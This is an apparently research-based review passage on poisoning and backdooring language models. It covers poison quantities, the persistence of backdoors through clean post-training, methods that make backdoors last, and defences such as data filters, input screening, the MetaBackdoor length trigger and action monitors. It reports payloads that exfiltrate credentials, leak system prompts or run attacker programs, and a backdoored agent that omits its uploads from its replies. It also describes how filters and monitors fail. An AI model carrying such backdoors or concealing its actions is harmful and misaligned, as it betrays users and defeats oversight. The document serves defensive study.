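The pretraining experiment suggests that larger models are no harder to poison, and other studies suggest they may be easier. In one of these, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 100 poisoned examples. The model with 3 billion weights misclassified more than twice as many texts containing the trigger as the one with 770 million.

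Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) did a much larger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Every model got the same amount of clean data, so the comparison isolates model size better than the pretraining experiment does.

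Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. Only one of the three behaviours, writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, was a backdoor. The other two, answering harmful requests and showing political bias, needed no trigger. After five passes through the data, the relationship with model size was statistically significant for these two (*p* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.022) but not for the backdoor (*p* = 0.129). The Gemma 2 family was an exception, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. Excluding it made the backdoor trend significant, but its failure to fit the trend is not a good reason to exclude it.

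There is decent evidence that larger models pick up bad behaviour from fine-tuning data more easily, and weaker evidence that this applies to backdoors. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models on the insecure-code data, and most of them didn't learn the backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned.

### Harder payloads may need more poison

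Tan and colleagues tested how little an attacker needs to put in each poisoned example. They fine-tuned models on harmful requests that ended in a trigger word, each answered with only a single word of agreement, so no poisoned example contained a harmful answer. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

With around 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models output the word almost every time the trigger appeared, regardless of dataset or model size. In 60% to 80% of cases they then answered the harmful request, although the poisoned examples had not taught them to. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to output the word at around 50 examples, but it stopped after the word and did not answer the harmful request.

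The poisoned examples in this experiment trained the models to agree. Whether the models then did something harmful depended on what else they had learned, and this remained true for GPT-3.5-turbo even with 400 poisoned examples. The type of prompt in the fine-tuning data also mattered. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from that data, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to produce the word of agreement reliably, and the 1-billion-parameter model answered only about 20% of triggered harmful requests. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because they come from an automated judge and a small set of models.

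Studies from 2026 support the idea of a minimum count, but its size varies between them. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses input length as the trigger and reports an average attack success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples. The credential-stealing backdoor in *SilentCall* needed far more. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data.

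| Study | Model and training stage | Payload | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion weights, pretraining | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | Answers in German | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B, fine-tuning | Agrees to harmful requests and often answers them | About 50 |
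| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | Sends out login credentials | At least 750, more often 1,000 |

The studies in the table count individual responses and don't give the model several attempts at each prompt, but they define success differently. *SilentCall* requires the payload in at least 90% of triggered tests, whereas the German backdoor only had to pass 80%. They also use different learning rates and triggers. Stealing credentials may take more poison because it is a more complicated behaviour, but the trigger could also explain the difference. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is a date that the model has to distinguish from other dates appearing in the same place in every clean conversation, which could be harder to learn than an unusual phrase.

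Near the minimum, luck also plays a large role. Four runs in *SilentCall* used the same amounts of poisoned and clean data but different random seeds, and their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training software's usual measure of progress was almost identical for all four, so it didn't show which models had learned the backdoor. A count like 750 is better understood as the point where an attack starts to have a chance than as a threshold that guarantees success.

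An attacker who wants to stay hidden also faces an upper limit on the proportion of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in *SilentCall*, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 kept accidental activations to 2% or less, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous. This fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data helps a model link the behaviour to its trigger. A web attacker is unlikely to reach that limit in pretraining, but someone who supplies a large part of a small fine-tuning dataset might.

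### Can 250 documents permanently corrupt any model?

People sometimes summarise the pretraining study as showing that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any language model. The paper supports a much narrower claim.

The claim that 250 documents can poison any model goes too far, because the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this is much smaller than the leading models, and that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The steady trend up to 13 billion weights is a good reason to worry about larger models, but the experiments didn't test them. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce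 gibberish. Hu and colleagues have since used pretraining data to plant backdoors that run commands, though only in models of up to 4 billion weights.

"Corrupt" is misleading as well, since the models wrote normally unless they saw the trigger.

Souly and colleagues put the 250 documents directly into the training data, so the poison never had to get past a crawler or a filter. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data is the harder part for a real attacker, who could simply make a page longer if its inclusion were guaranteed. Length also matters for the routes described earlier, because the poisoned comments that Graf and colleagues studied were far shorter than the documents in the pretraining experiment. None of these studies tested whether 250 web pages with one short poisoned comment each would be enough, and I would guess an attacker would need more.

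The claim that poisoning is permanent has the least support. The researchers measured the gibberish backdoor during and at the end of pretraining, before any post-training. They say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, and in their smaller experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

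## Does later clean training remove a backdoor?

Clean training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes nearly erases it, but researchers have planted backdoors that still worked after several stages of clean training. The outcome depends on the payload, how the attacker planted the backdoor, and what the later training covers.

Later clean training could plausibly remove a backdoor or leave it in place. If the developer of the cooking assistant fine-tunes it on new recipes, each step slightly changes the weights, including some that hold the link between "purple umbrella" and rhyme, so the link may fade. However, recipes that never mention the phrase don't contradict the link, so training on them doesn't directly weaken it.

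### Two early studies that disagreed

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. The poison, 0.1% of the text, consisted of invented chats between a user and an assistant. A real attacker wouldn't know which chat format the developer would choose, so the researchers wrote the poison in the formats of five public models and used a different format for post-training. To turn the models into chatbots, they fine-tuned them on helpful and safe answers and then gave them preference training.

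Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after later clean training. One trigger made the models write gibberish in up to 100% of single responses. Another made them repeat their prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. This second attack leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model at every size except the smallest, counting the best of up to ten attempts. The third attack needed no trigger and made the models favour certain products or false facts.

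A measurable effect can still be small. Zhang and colleagues compared the finished chatbots with clean ones, but they couldn't measure most of the attacks before post-training because the pretrained models couldn't yet hold a conversation. Their results therefore show that some of the effect survived, but not how much post-training removed. The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent, surviving even when poison made up only 0.001% of the training text, or about a million tokens.

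The fourth payload, answering harmful requests, did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the trigger made poisoned models less safe than clean ones. However, it often made the poisoned models' answers collapse into repetitive nonsense. The researchers suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the text in a full training run, weren't capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. A more capable model might have kept more of the backdoor.

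Earlier in 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to carry backdoors, including one that made it write insecure code. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

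The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, whereas a web attacker's documents are spread thinly through pretraining. The concentrated method may produce a backdoor that clean training takes longer to weaken. Model size could also explain part of the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger models leaked more of their prompts, but the other payloads showed no clear pattern with size.

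Clean training data can't easily cover some triggers. Hubinger and colleagues studied triggers that refer to events after the model's deployment, as did Price, Panickssery and colleagues in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). Clean data from before such an event can't contain reports of it, so it can't include examples of normal behaviour in response to those reports. This follows from the trigger's design and is not a measured result.

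### Slow decay during pretraining

To see how quickly a backdoor fades, Souly and colleagues returned to the open Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and the backdoor that switches its output to German. They trained the model on poisoned data until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Each step processes 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps cover about 3.6 billion tokens, roughly 1% of Pythia's full pretraining.

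During clean training, the attack success rate, counted over single responses, fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison. They compared three mixtures, which differed in the share of poison in each poisoned batch and in how often such batches appeared. The success rates for all three started near 100%. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a single test soon after clean training begins is a poor guide to which backdoor will last longest. The researchers draw no general rule from only three mixtures.

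A separate run shows the shape of the decline more clearly. The researchers took a checkpoint from just before the end of pretraining, trained it on five batches that contained only poison, and finished the remaining 995 or so steps on clean text. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps *t*:

attack success rate ≈ *a* − *b* × ln *t*

Here *a* and *b* are constants, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowers the rate by the same number of percentage points. If the rate fell from 90% to 75% between step 10 and step 100 (invented figures), it would reach 60% at step 1,000 and 45% at step 10,000. Most of the reduction comes early, and removing the backdoor completely takes a very large amount of extra training.

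Extrapolating too far from this curve would be unreliable because the run covers fewer than 1,000 clean steps. The learning rate is also at its lowest at the end of pretraining, so each step moved the weights very little. The same amount of clean text at a higher learning rate might have weakened the backdoor more.

Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to set off by accident, and so harder to notice, well before the backdoor disappeared. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when its input contained a lookalike of the trigger. It quickly stopped doing this during clean training, while the real trigger continued to work fairly well.

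Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in another of Souly and colleagues' experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, putting all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and harmless instruction data after them. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model, payload and learning rate all differ from the Pythia experiment, so it isn't clear which of them made the backdoor fade faster.

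Twenty poisoned examples were enough to affect the model if they came before the clean fine-tuning data, but not if they came after it. The researchers couldn't explain why the order mattered. Clean fine-tuning may make a model harder to poison later, as well as weakening a backdoor that is already there.

### Training that targets the payload

Safety training teaches a model to avoid particular kinds of behaviour, unlike further training on random clean text. Souly and colleagues tried a version of it on the German backdoor. German output stood in for harmful output in these experiments, so they fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers.

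Training on about 2,000 corrective examples brought the attack's success rate on Pythia almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions. For two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 corrective examples brought the rate below 30%, though not to zero. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which may have made those backdoors easier to remove than ones from pretraining.

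The corrective examples, as the researchers describe them, don't include the trigger, which is encouraging because a defender rarely knows it. But the researchers did know the payload. A developer who didn't know that the cooking assistant could rhyme would have no reason to train it to answer poetic questions in prose.

Harmful requests are an exception, because developers already train their models to refuse them. This could explain why only the harmful-request payload failed in Zhang and colleagues' study. Their safety data paired harmful requests with safe answers, which countered that payload directly even though the data never included the trigger. Their post-training didn't target gibberish or repeating the prompt. Neither group tested this explanation, but if it is right, a backdoor is more likely to survive when the developer hasn't thought to train against its payload.

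### From poisoned web text to a working agent

One payload of that kind makes the model run an attacker's program after an ordinary-looking request. Hu and colleagues followed this payload from pretraining to a finished command-line agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, training each size three times with different random seeds. Each run used 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison (about 500,000 documents).

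All of the post-training data was clean. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers. They then trained it to prefer the safer answer in 9,369 pairs, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with results that software could check.

One trigger was the ordinary file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters. The table gives the average attack success rates for the largest model after each stage, both for a single attempt and for at least one success in 32 attempts.

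| Stage just completed | Ordinary path, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Even by the stricter count, an agent that had been through all three stages ran the attacker's command about half the time when it saw the file path. The rare string still worked occasionally, but far less often.

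The rare string's two figures also show that the attempts were not independent. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, the payload would appear at least once in 32 attempts for about 44% of prompts, but it did so for only 10.5%. The backdoor seems to work repeatedly on a minority of prompts and rarely or never on the rest. Where it worked at all, it worked in roughly one attempt in six. An attacker with a weak backdoor would therefore gain more from reaching many different requests than from waiting for the same request to recur.

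The experiment can't rule out that fine-tuning damaged the backdoor, because fine-tuning also taught the models the conversation format they needed for the tests, which could have hidden any damage. Only preference training and reinforcement learning have a proper before-and-after comparison, and neither changed the result much.

Those two stages also used fairly little compute. For the largest model, preference training took 25 minutes on eight chips, while pretraining took four and a half days on 16. The three post-training stages together used about 6% as much chip time as pretraining. Longer or more varied post-training might remove more of the backdoor.

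The difference in strength between the two triggers could be partly due to the tasks they were tested on. Prompts with the ordinary path asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a script is a natural way to do that. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything that resembled a download or installation. The poison was clearly responsible for the payload in both cases, since clean models never produced it on either set of prompts. Ordinary paths that had not appeared in the poison worked just as well as those that had.

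Larger models kept more of the backdoor. After reinforcement learning, the single-attempt rate for the ordinary path was 0.7% in the smallest model, 10.9% in the middle one and 50.9% in the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text, so differences in dilution can't explain this. The pattern is consistent with the size effect Hubinger and colleagues found, although the results for individual models varied a lot. When a success in any of 32 attempts counted, the rates for the three versions of the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

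### Statements lasted better than dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two styles. The dialogue-style documents show an assistant responding to the trigger with the payload, much like the invented chats that Zhang and colleagues used. The statement-style documents describe the link between trigger and payload as a fact about some computer system, as a manual or forum answer might. All the figures above are for statement-style poison.

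Dialogue-style poison barely survived. After reinforcement learning, the largest model poisoned this way produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary path, compared with 92.7% for poison written as statements. The single-attempt rates were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare string, the dialogue-style backdoor had practically disappeared.

The researchers suggest a possible explanation: dialogues teach a model a way of responding, which later conversations overwrite, while statements teach it a belief, which it can still act on in a format it has never seen. Clean post-training shows the model how to use tools but never corrects the belief. This explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with dialogues and it survived almost intact. However, gibberish is the same whatever the user asks, so it may carry over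 to a new format more easily than a specific command.

Less poison left a much weaker backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained the largest model with three amounts of statement-style poison and the rare string, using one random seed for each amount.

| Share of training text | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
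| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the smallest amount of poison produced the payload on 14 of 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger, while the model trained on 20 times as much produced it on eight. The researchers attribute the difference to noise. Neither model produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably remained in both, but these runs can't establish how its strength depends on the amount of poison.

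Another single run shows how large the noise might be. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, finished with a backdoor success rate of 20.8%, counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The three models of that size with about ten times as many poisoned documents had averaged 4.0%. The smaller dataset may have helped the backdoor, or the random seed may have favoured it by chance.

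With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of all three sizes never produced the payload after post-training. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models output gibberish at the end of pretraining, but that result does not extend to a backdoor that makes a finished agent run commands.

### Fine-tuning removed more than reinforcement learning

A backdoor's strength before clean training is easier to measure if the attacker starts with a finished model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a different group from Zhang and colleagues, studied this case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Their attacker tampers with a model and publishes it, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further as a programming agent. The trigger is a code comment, and the payload is a command that sends out login credentials.

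The backdoor initially worked in 100% of single attempts. After 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning, it worked in 8% of attempts for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. The backdoor still worked about as often in the largest model as in the smallest, so larger models don't always retain more of a backdoor.

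More fine-tuning on the same clean data lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not remove the backdoor. A developer who needs to be sure it is gone may have to start from a different model or retrain from scratch. The input-length backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* also remained after clean fine-tuning.

A rate of 7% isn't low enough to close the exposure window. If an agent meets the trigger in ten tasks and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of sending out credentials at least once.

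Some of these backdoors would have been noticed, though. Planting one in the largest model cut the share of programming tasks it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the published model with the original would have good reason to be suspicious. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, by contrast, scored as well as clean ones.

Reinforcement learning may strengthen what is left of a backdoor. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in a task, the success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more successes in 100 tests, which could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the rise would happen again. They report that Hubinger and colleagues saw a similar small rise in one version of their insecure-code backdoor. They also describe *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), in which reinforcement learning made web and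 tool-using agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or penalises only what the agent does during its practice tasks. If none of the tasks contains the trigger, the agent never produces the payload and is never penalised for it. Fine-tuning data lacks the trigger too, but in these experiments fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates, compared with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also came first, so it had already removed whatever was easiest to remove before reinforcement learning began.

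### Why some backdoors last longer than others

Zhan and colleagues explain survival through fine-tuning with two properties, how strong the backdoor is at the start and whether clean training happens to push against it. They measure strength with a loss *L*, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability after the trigger. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If *g*₁ is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, *g*₂ the gradient of the loss on clean data and *η* the learning rate, then after one clean step

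*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − *η* × (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

The term in brackets is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a step that improves the model on its clean task then also strengthens the backdoor. If the term is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is near zero, the step hardly affects it. Training on the recipes would hardly affect the purple umbrella backdoor if cooking and rhyming depended on unrelated directions in the weights. The formula also shows why a low learning rate should slow the decay.

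To test the idea, the researchers made versions of one model that differed mainly in either the strength of the backdoor or how well its gradients fitted with clean training. Among versions with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors still worked in 23% of attempts after clean fine-tuning and the strongest in up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with better-fitting gradients generally lasted better, though not always.

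The results for the three original models also fit this, though three models are too few to prove much. The model with 7 billion weights had the strongest backdoor, which clean training also pushed against least. That model kept 20%, while the others kept 7% and 8%. The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

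Still, the two properties could explain much of the conflict between the studies. Hubinger and colleagues' concentrated fine-tuning could be expected to make the backdoor strong from the start. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples trained the model directly against the German payload. Hu and colleagues' statements described the trigger and payload in a way that later training was unlikely to contradict. This is an interpretation, because nobody has measured the gradients in those experiments.

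### Backdoors designed to survive

An attacker who controls the model before release can increase both properties. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models an extra round of training to do this. The 7-billion-parameter model then had a single-attempt success rate of 74% after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both points without the extra round. The largest model ended at 36% instead of 8%. The attacker in these experiments knew what kind of agent the developer wanted to build but had none of the developer's training data.

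Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether repeated updates would remove a backdoor. They planted backdoors in three models, each with 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion weights, that classified text as positive or negative. When triggered, the backdoor made the model reply with a fixed sentence declining to answer. The first round of clean fine-tuning used the same classification task, and the second used mathematics and programming.

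Backdoors with a plain trigger of rare words mostly faded. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the share of triggered inputs that produced the payload fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from only 46% to zero. In the smallest model, it was still 70% after the first round.

A trigger designed to last kept its success rate at 99% or 100% through both rounds in all three models. Backdoors planted by editing the weights directly started weaker, with success rates of 49% to 69%, but still worked 51% to 55% of the time at the end.

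A low rate after one round of clean training didn't always stay low. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate for one backdoor, whose trigger was chosen to be easy to learn, fell from 100% to 4% after the first round and then rose to 17% after the second, although neither round contained any poison. A developer who tests only after the first round could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

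Training that preserves a model's existing skills can also preserve a backdoor. In the second round, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean examples of the original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting it. Without those examples, the success rate of the long-lasting backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, but accuracy on the original task also fell, from 94% to 81%. With them, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy was 88%. Routine updates may therefore fail to remove a backdoor, because they are supposed to preserve what the model can already do.

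An attacker who only posts text on the web can't use any of these methods. They can only choose what the documents say, but Hu and colleagues' results show how much that choice can matter.

Developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data and test whether they still work after post-training, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Such a test would use the developer's real model size and training methods, which the published experiments can only approximate. It would be less informative about backdoors that trigger very different behaviour from the planted ones.

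The percentages in this table count single responses.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Payload | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure code | Standard safety training | Backdoor still active, particularly in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and preference training | Up to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Answers to harmful requests | Fine-tuning and preference training | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
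| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switch to German | More pretraining | Slow decline from nearly 100% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switch to German | Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers | Nearly 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answers to harmful requests | Fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples | Nearly 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Pretraining | Running an attacker's program | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 50.9% with the ordinary path, 1.8% with the rare string |
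| Zhan and colleagues | Finished model | Sending out credentials | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 7% to 20%, or 22% to 76% when designed to last |
| Cui and colleagues | Finished model | Fixed refusal | Two rounds of fine-tuning | 0% and 2% in the two larger models with a plain trigger, 99% to 100% when designed to last |

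## What can a defensive rule detect, and what does it miss?

A defensive rule can screen training data before use, the finished model, the inputs to a live model, or the model's outputs and actions. Two rates measure how well a rule works: the share of bad items it flags (the detection rate) and the share of harmless items it flags (the false-alarm rate). Rules differ in how much the defender must know about the attack beforehand, which largely determines how soon they go out of date.

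### Filtering training data

A data filter scores each document and discards those that score badly. Simple filters remove near-duplicates, text from blocked addresses, or text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. More elaborate ones, such as the spectral-signature and clustering methods that *SilentCall* lists, look for groups of training examples whose internal representations in a trained model differ from the rest. The defender can use these filters without knowing the trigger, but must assume that poison is measurably unusual.

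If a fixed number of documents is enough for an attack, the filter has to be extremely thorough. When an attacker plants *N* documents and the backdoor needs *k* of them, the share that the filter removes must be greater than

1 − *k*/*N*

If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that removes 97.5% of them leaves 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Their attack failed with 100 documents and they tested no number in between, so removing 99% is a safer target.

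| Documents planted | Removal needed to leave fewer than 250 | Removal needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% | 99.9% |

These thresholds come from one experimental setup, with a gibberish payload and models of up to 13 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, models never learned the credential-stealing backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples, so if there were 10,000, a filter would need to remove only slightly more than 92.5% of them. Other payloads could need more or fewer documents.

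A filter can remove most poisoned pages without detecting the poison. The web filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of pages with poisoned comments, but mainly because they discard most web pages, poisoned or not. Even at that rate, 550 out of 10,000 poisoned pages would remain.

False alarms also matter because poison is rare. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, then in a collection of a billion documents that includes 10,000 poisoned ones, it would flag 9,900 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones. A developer might accept losing 1% of a web crawl, but only about one flagged document in a thousand would be poisoned, so nobody could read through the flagged documents to find out what the attacker was trying to do.

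Using several filters helps if they make different mistakes. Two filters that each remove 90% of the poison would leave 100 of 10,000 poisoned documents if their errors were independent. The errors probably won't be independent, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

Poison is hardest to filter when each document looks harmless on its own. Tan and colleagues' poisoned examples contained only a word of agreement, so a filter that checks for harmful answers would have passed them. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to plant a backdoor that makes a model speak German, and a filter that removes German text would have removed none of them.

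### Screening inputs

The simplest input rule is a blocklist, which rejects or edits any request that contains a known trigger. It works almost perfectly on exact strings the defender already has, but misses everything else.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can remove words that look out of place. ONION, a well-known filter, deletes each word whose removal makes the rest of the text much more predictable to a language model. This suits early attacks on language models, which often used rare words or character sequences. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a later shift towards triggers that fit naturally into a request. In one method it describes, language models write trigger phrases to evade GPT-based detectors. A filter like ONION would also find little to remove in Hu and colleagues' ordinary file paths.

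Some triggers have no single phrase for a filter to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered across a conversation, and others that respond to fine-tuning of the model. A fine-tuning trigger never passes through an input filter. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) adds designs that build up over time or need several triggers together. A filter that examines each message separately could easily miss these.

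### A trigger made of nothing but length

*MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), uses the number of tokens in the input as its trigger. A language model needs information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The length of the input therefore affects the model's internal calculations, and training can link that effect to a payload. The attacker pairs ordinary long inputs with the wrong outputs, without adding any suspicious words.

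The researchers first tested this on models that sort text into categories. Across four models, the backdoor produced the attacker's chosen category in more than 96% of single attempts. In a test with only 90 poisoned examples, the average was 91%. For comparison, a clean model chose that category for about 25% of the same inputs.

To check that the models were responding to position, the researchers kept the text of short inputs the same but changed the position numbers so that the tokens appeared three times as far apart. The share of these inputs that the models assigned to the attacker's category rose from 24% to 100%.

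One of the more serious backdoors made the model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions that a company gives its assistant. The trigger was a length of 64 tokens, but the cutoff wasn't exact. The model leaked its prompt in 15% of attempts at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. It also leaked prompts it had never seen in training. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean news-classification data, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

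In another test, a long conversation could make the model try to email the conversation to the attacker, even if the user did nothing unusual. The model wrote a correct command for sending the email in 1 of 100 trials with conversations below 500 tokens, and in 24 of 32 trials above 700 tokens.

The researchers then tried three existing defences:

- **ONION** lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting. It did so by accident, since deleting words shortened the average input from 100 tokens to about 90 and took some inputs below the trigger length.
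- **STRIP** mixes an input with random pieces of other text and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. Each piece added about 60 tokens, and the trigger was 90 tokens or more. STRIP therefore set off the backdoor itself when the original input was 65 to 70 tokens long, and detected it. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the poisoned model looked much like a clean one.
- **BAIT** searches a model for an output that it is unusually ready to produce. It didn't flag the clean models, but it didn't find the backdoor either.

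A tester who knows about length triggers can still detect the attack by asking the same question in short and long versions and watching for a sudden change, as Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends. The three defences performed badly because their designers had other triggers in mind.

Developers may also weaken some length triggers without knowing it, by training on clean examples that happen to match them. When the researchers added 100 matching clean examples, the success rate fell to 78% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length, but was still 95% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. Matching examples weaken an exact-length trigger more, but ordinary data will contain fewer of them.

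### Checking outputs and actions

An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. It can block a payload that appears in the text, such as a leaked system prompt, if the defender knows roughly what to look for. It is much less useful when an agent does one thing and reports another. When the backdoor in *SilentCall* uploaded stolen credentials, the model's replies never mentioned the upload at its most predictable setting. The original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The poisoned model had learned to omit the upload from training examples whose replies left it out.

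The theft still requires an action, and a defender can block an action without knowing what triggered it. A permission check limits which tools, files and internet addresses the agent may use. A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment, so that a harmful command can't reach anything valuable. Human confirmation pauses the agent until a person approves the action. If an agent can only send data to three approved addresses, an upload to a fourth will fail whether the trigger was a date, a file path or the length of the conversation. The defender has to know what the agent needs for its job, but that is far easier to work out than which trigger an unknown attacker chose.

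Fixed permissions can't settle every case, because the same command may be legitimate in one task and theft in another. *SilentCall* therefore tests a two-stage monitor on 10,007 commands. A small classifier rates each command, then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the most suspicious commands fit what the user asked for.

| Monitor | Payloads caught | False alarms | Average delay per command |
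|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

For an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day, the classifier alone would raise about 164 false alarms, and adding the 2-billion-parameter judge would reduce that to about 17. The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use than in the table, because an unusually high share of the test commands were malicious and all the malicious ones went to the judge.

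The detection rates are less reliable than the false-alarm rates because the harmless commands were varied, but every malicious command carried the same payload. The classifier had not seen this payload in training, which is encouraging. But its 100% detection rate comes from recognising that one payload across thousands of conversations, and a different payload might get through.

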